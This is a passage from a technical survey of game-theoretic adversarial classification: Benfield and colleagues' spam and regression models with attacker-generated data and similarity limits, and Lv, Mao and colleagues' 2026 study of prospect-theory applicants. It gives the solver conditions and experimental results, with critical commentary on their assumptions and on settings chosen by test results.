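Before most of these solvers appeared, Benfield and colleagues had proposed one for their pessimistic 2024 model, in which the attacker generates spam. The generator uses random numbers zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which stay fixed throughout training. The value of word j in message i is

½(1 + tanh(αⱼ(zᵢⱼ − βⱼ))).

This is close to 1 if zᵢⱼ exceeds βⱼ and close to 0 otherwise, so βⱼ is roughly the share of messages without the word. The parameter αⱼ sets how sharp the jump is. The attacker chooses all the α and β, together written θ, to minimise the logistic loss with the labels reversed. The learner minimises the ordinary logistic loss on old mail and generated spam.

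The learner's solver looks for a point that satisfies

- ∇_w J_L = 0
- ∇_θ J_L − λ∇_θ J_A = 0, with λ ≥ 0
- ∇_θ J_A = 0.

The last condition represents the attacker's best reply, and the one above it represents the choice of the reply that hurts the learner most. With 1,000 words, the system has 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. Benfield and colleagues solve it with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which repeatedly approximates the equations by linear ones and takes the step that minimizes the sum of their squared errors plus a penalty on long steps.

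The condition ∇_w J_L = 0 holds the generated spam fixed, as a Nash player would, whereas a leader accounts for the attacker's reaction. In the one-input game at γ = 1, the leader's solution is w = 1 with x̂ = 1/2, but the slope of J_L in w with the input held fixed is −0.5, so the solution fails the condition. The theorem behind the conditions excludes such games by assuming that the attacker's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from its nearest best reply. Near a smooth minimum, the cost rises only with the square of that distance, so the assumption fails for most attackers with smooth costs.

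The model also does not show that pessimism matters for spam. The proof that several best replies exist matches each θ with another that generates the same email, so the learner's loss is the same for both. Strictly speaking, a spammer in this model has no best reply to a filter with at least one non-zero weight, because the curve approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

In the experiments, α started at 1,000, which makes the curve almost flat except very close to the jump. The third condition then nearly holds for many values of β, whether or not the spam evades the filter well, which probably helps explain why the results depended heavily on the starting value of β. The most reliable starting value was the word frequencies of a random sample of training messages.

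Benfield and colleagues tested the filters on 68,338 emails from the TREC collections of 2006 and 2007, and on about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They trained the filters on the 2,000 oldest items in each collection, then used them to classify the rest year by year. They measured performance by the P4 score, which, unlike the F-measure, is zero for a filter that blocks everything.

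On the emails, the new filter was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001. From 2003 it beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter every year for at least one of the seven amounts of generated spam tested. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's filter was better from 2004 to 2006. From 2007 the new filter matched or beat it for at least one amount, and from 2012 to 2014 the new filter was better for all seven. Small amounts worked best, equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training set.

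Picking the best of seven settings after seeing the test results favours the new filter, so the reviews from 2012 to 2014 are the strongest evidence for it. The email results by year are harder to interpret because the 2006 collection contains false dates, and much of the spam in the earlier test years probably wasn't written in those years.

### Limits on similarity, 2025

The two models of 2025, one for spam and one for regression, add the limit on cosine similarity described earlier. With a threshold δ and g = δ − cos(x̂, x), the conditions for one altered item are

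- ∇_w J_L = 0
- ∇_x̂ J_L − λ∇_x̂ J_A − μ∇g = 0
- ∇_x̂ J_A + ν∇g = 0
- g ≤ 0, the multipliers λ, μ and ν are not negative, and μg = νg = 0.

Benfield and colleagues turn the last line into equations using the function √(a² + b²) − a − b, which is zero exactly when a and b are both nonnegative and at least one is zero. The solver is again Levenberg–Marquardt, and the first condition still holds the attack fixed.

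For spam, x is a list of 512 numbers that the language model BERT assigns to an email. A limit on cosine similarity restricts the direction of this vector but not its length. If some permitted direction gives a negative score, the spammer can lower the score indefinitely by lengthening the vector. If every permitted direction gives a positive score, the spammer can bring the score ever closer to zero, without reaching it, by shortening the vector. A best reply therefore exists only if the lowest-scoring direction scores exactly zero, and any exact solution of the conditions gives every altered email a score of zero. Spammers presumably can't stretch the vectors of real emails like this, so the model also needs a limit on length.

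The experiments used the same emails and the Amazon reviews up to 2012. The attacker could alter 1, 2, 5 or 10 training items, with δ at 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. With the best setting for each year, the filter beat logistic regression on every test set. It also generally beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter, though not on the 2006 emails. Its advantage over the 2024 model was smaller, but its results varied far less over 100 random starts.

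These gains again depend on choosing settings by their test results. For a fixed setting, the median filter hardly differed from logistic regression. Benfield and colleagues found a Euclidean distance of at most 0.021 between the two filters' yearly P4 scores, taken over all years together. A δ of 0.9, which gave the attacker the most freedom, had the worst median.

The regression model takes its attacker from the least-squares game but replaces the modification cost with the similarity limit. For example, a seller might understate the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The target z is again the true value plus a fixed amount. Benfield and colleagues trained the model on 4,898 wines and 414 houses and altered 10% of the test items towards targets two standard deviations too high. The game-based model had the lowest error at δ = 0.95 when the attacker could alter one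 wine or two houses in training. With many altered items, its error was about the same as that of ordinary regression.

The cosine limit hardly restrains this attacker. A seller who raises every feature by the same percentage keeps a similarity of 1, so they can reach any positive target if the original prediction is positive. Every best reply then makes the model predict z, and the learner's loss on that house is (z − y)² whatever the weights are. As long as the model predicts positive prices for altered houses, the exact solution of the game is ordinary regression on the unaltered data. The improvement must come from the solver's conditions, which hold the altered data fixed, rather than from the learner's commitment. The test attackers also replied to an initial model rather than the one being tested.

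Benfield and colleagues also compare how far the attacker moved each feature. They treat chlorides in wine, which barely moved, as easy to exploit, and distance to the station, which moved most, as resistant. But an attacker may also barely move a feature because it has little weight in the model. To distinguish these two explanations, one would have to multiply each change by the feature's weight.

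### People who misjudge the odds, 2026

In all these games the attacker minimises its true cost. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, study strategic classification, such as loan or hiring decisions, with applicants who follow prospect theory. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from rational choice under risk. An applicant who changes x to x̂ at a cost c, and then has a probability p of acceptance, gets the utility

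π(p)(1 − r)^a − κπ(1 − p)r^b − κλc^b.

The number r is the applicant's rough idea of the chance of acceptance, rounded to steps such as 0.2. Losses count κ times as much as gains, and λ is the weight of the cost. π distorts probabilities:

π(p) = p^g/(p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

The default values are a = 0.8, b = 0.7, κ = 2.25 and g = 0.7. With these values, people treat a 5% chance as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.

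Suppose an alteration with c = 0.4 and λ = 1 raises the probability of acceptance from 30% to 80%. The rational applicant in the standard model values acceptance at 1 and rejection at −1, so the expected gain is 1 and the alteration is worth making. A biased applicant with r = 0.4 perceives a gain of about 0.63 and a cost of 1.18, and so does not alter the data.

Only the applicant's reply changes in the leader's problem. The learner still minimises its expected loss, but on the x̂ that maximises the applicant's biased utility. A learner that wrongly expects rational replies may raise its threshold against exaggeration that doesn't happen and reject qualified people who were honest, or it may let through people who exaggerate more than a rational applicant would.

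Lv and colleagues state that an equilibrium exists if the sets of choices are compact and the functions are continuous. Their proof treats the learner's cost as a continuous function of its model. That assumption fails when the attacker's reply jumps between equally good alterations, as in the example where the learner minimises w² + x̂.

They trained logistic regression for either rational or biased replies and tested both versions on simulated populations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

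| Data | Trained for rational replies: rational people | Biased people | Trained for biased replies: rational people | Biased people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78.5 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| Credit cards | 76.1 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 82.4 |
| Diabetes | 70.3 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| German credit | 74.3 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Spam | 83.9 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 89.3 |
| Mobile payments | 81.6 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |

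Training the learner to expect biased replies raised accuracy on biased people by 9 to 13 percentage points. On rational people, it lowered accuracy by about three points on the income data and made little difference elsewhere. The simulated people followed the utility function that the learner assumed, with slightly different parameters for each group, so these gains show how much a correct model of the applicants helps. The spam result is less informative than the others because spammers who test messages automatically may not share the biases of a loan applicant.

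Data from experiments with human participants provide better evidence. In a hiring task, training the learner to expect biased replies raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% and halved the average distance between predicted and actual alterations. In a medical task, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.3%. Lv and colleagues estimated the bias parameters from the same two data sets, so the gains might be smaller for new people.
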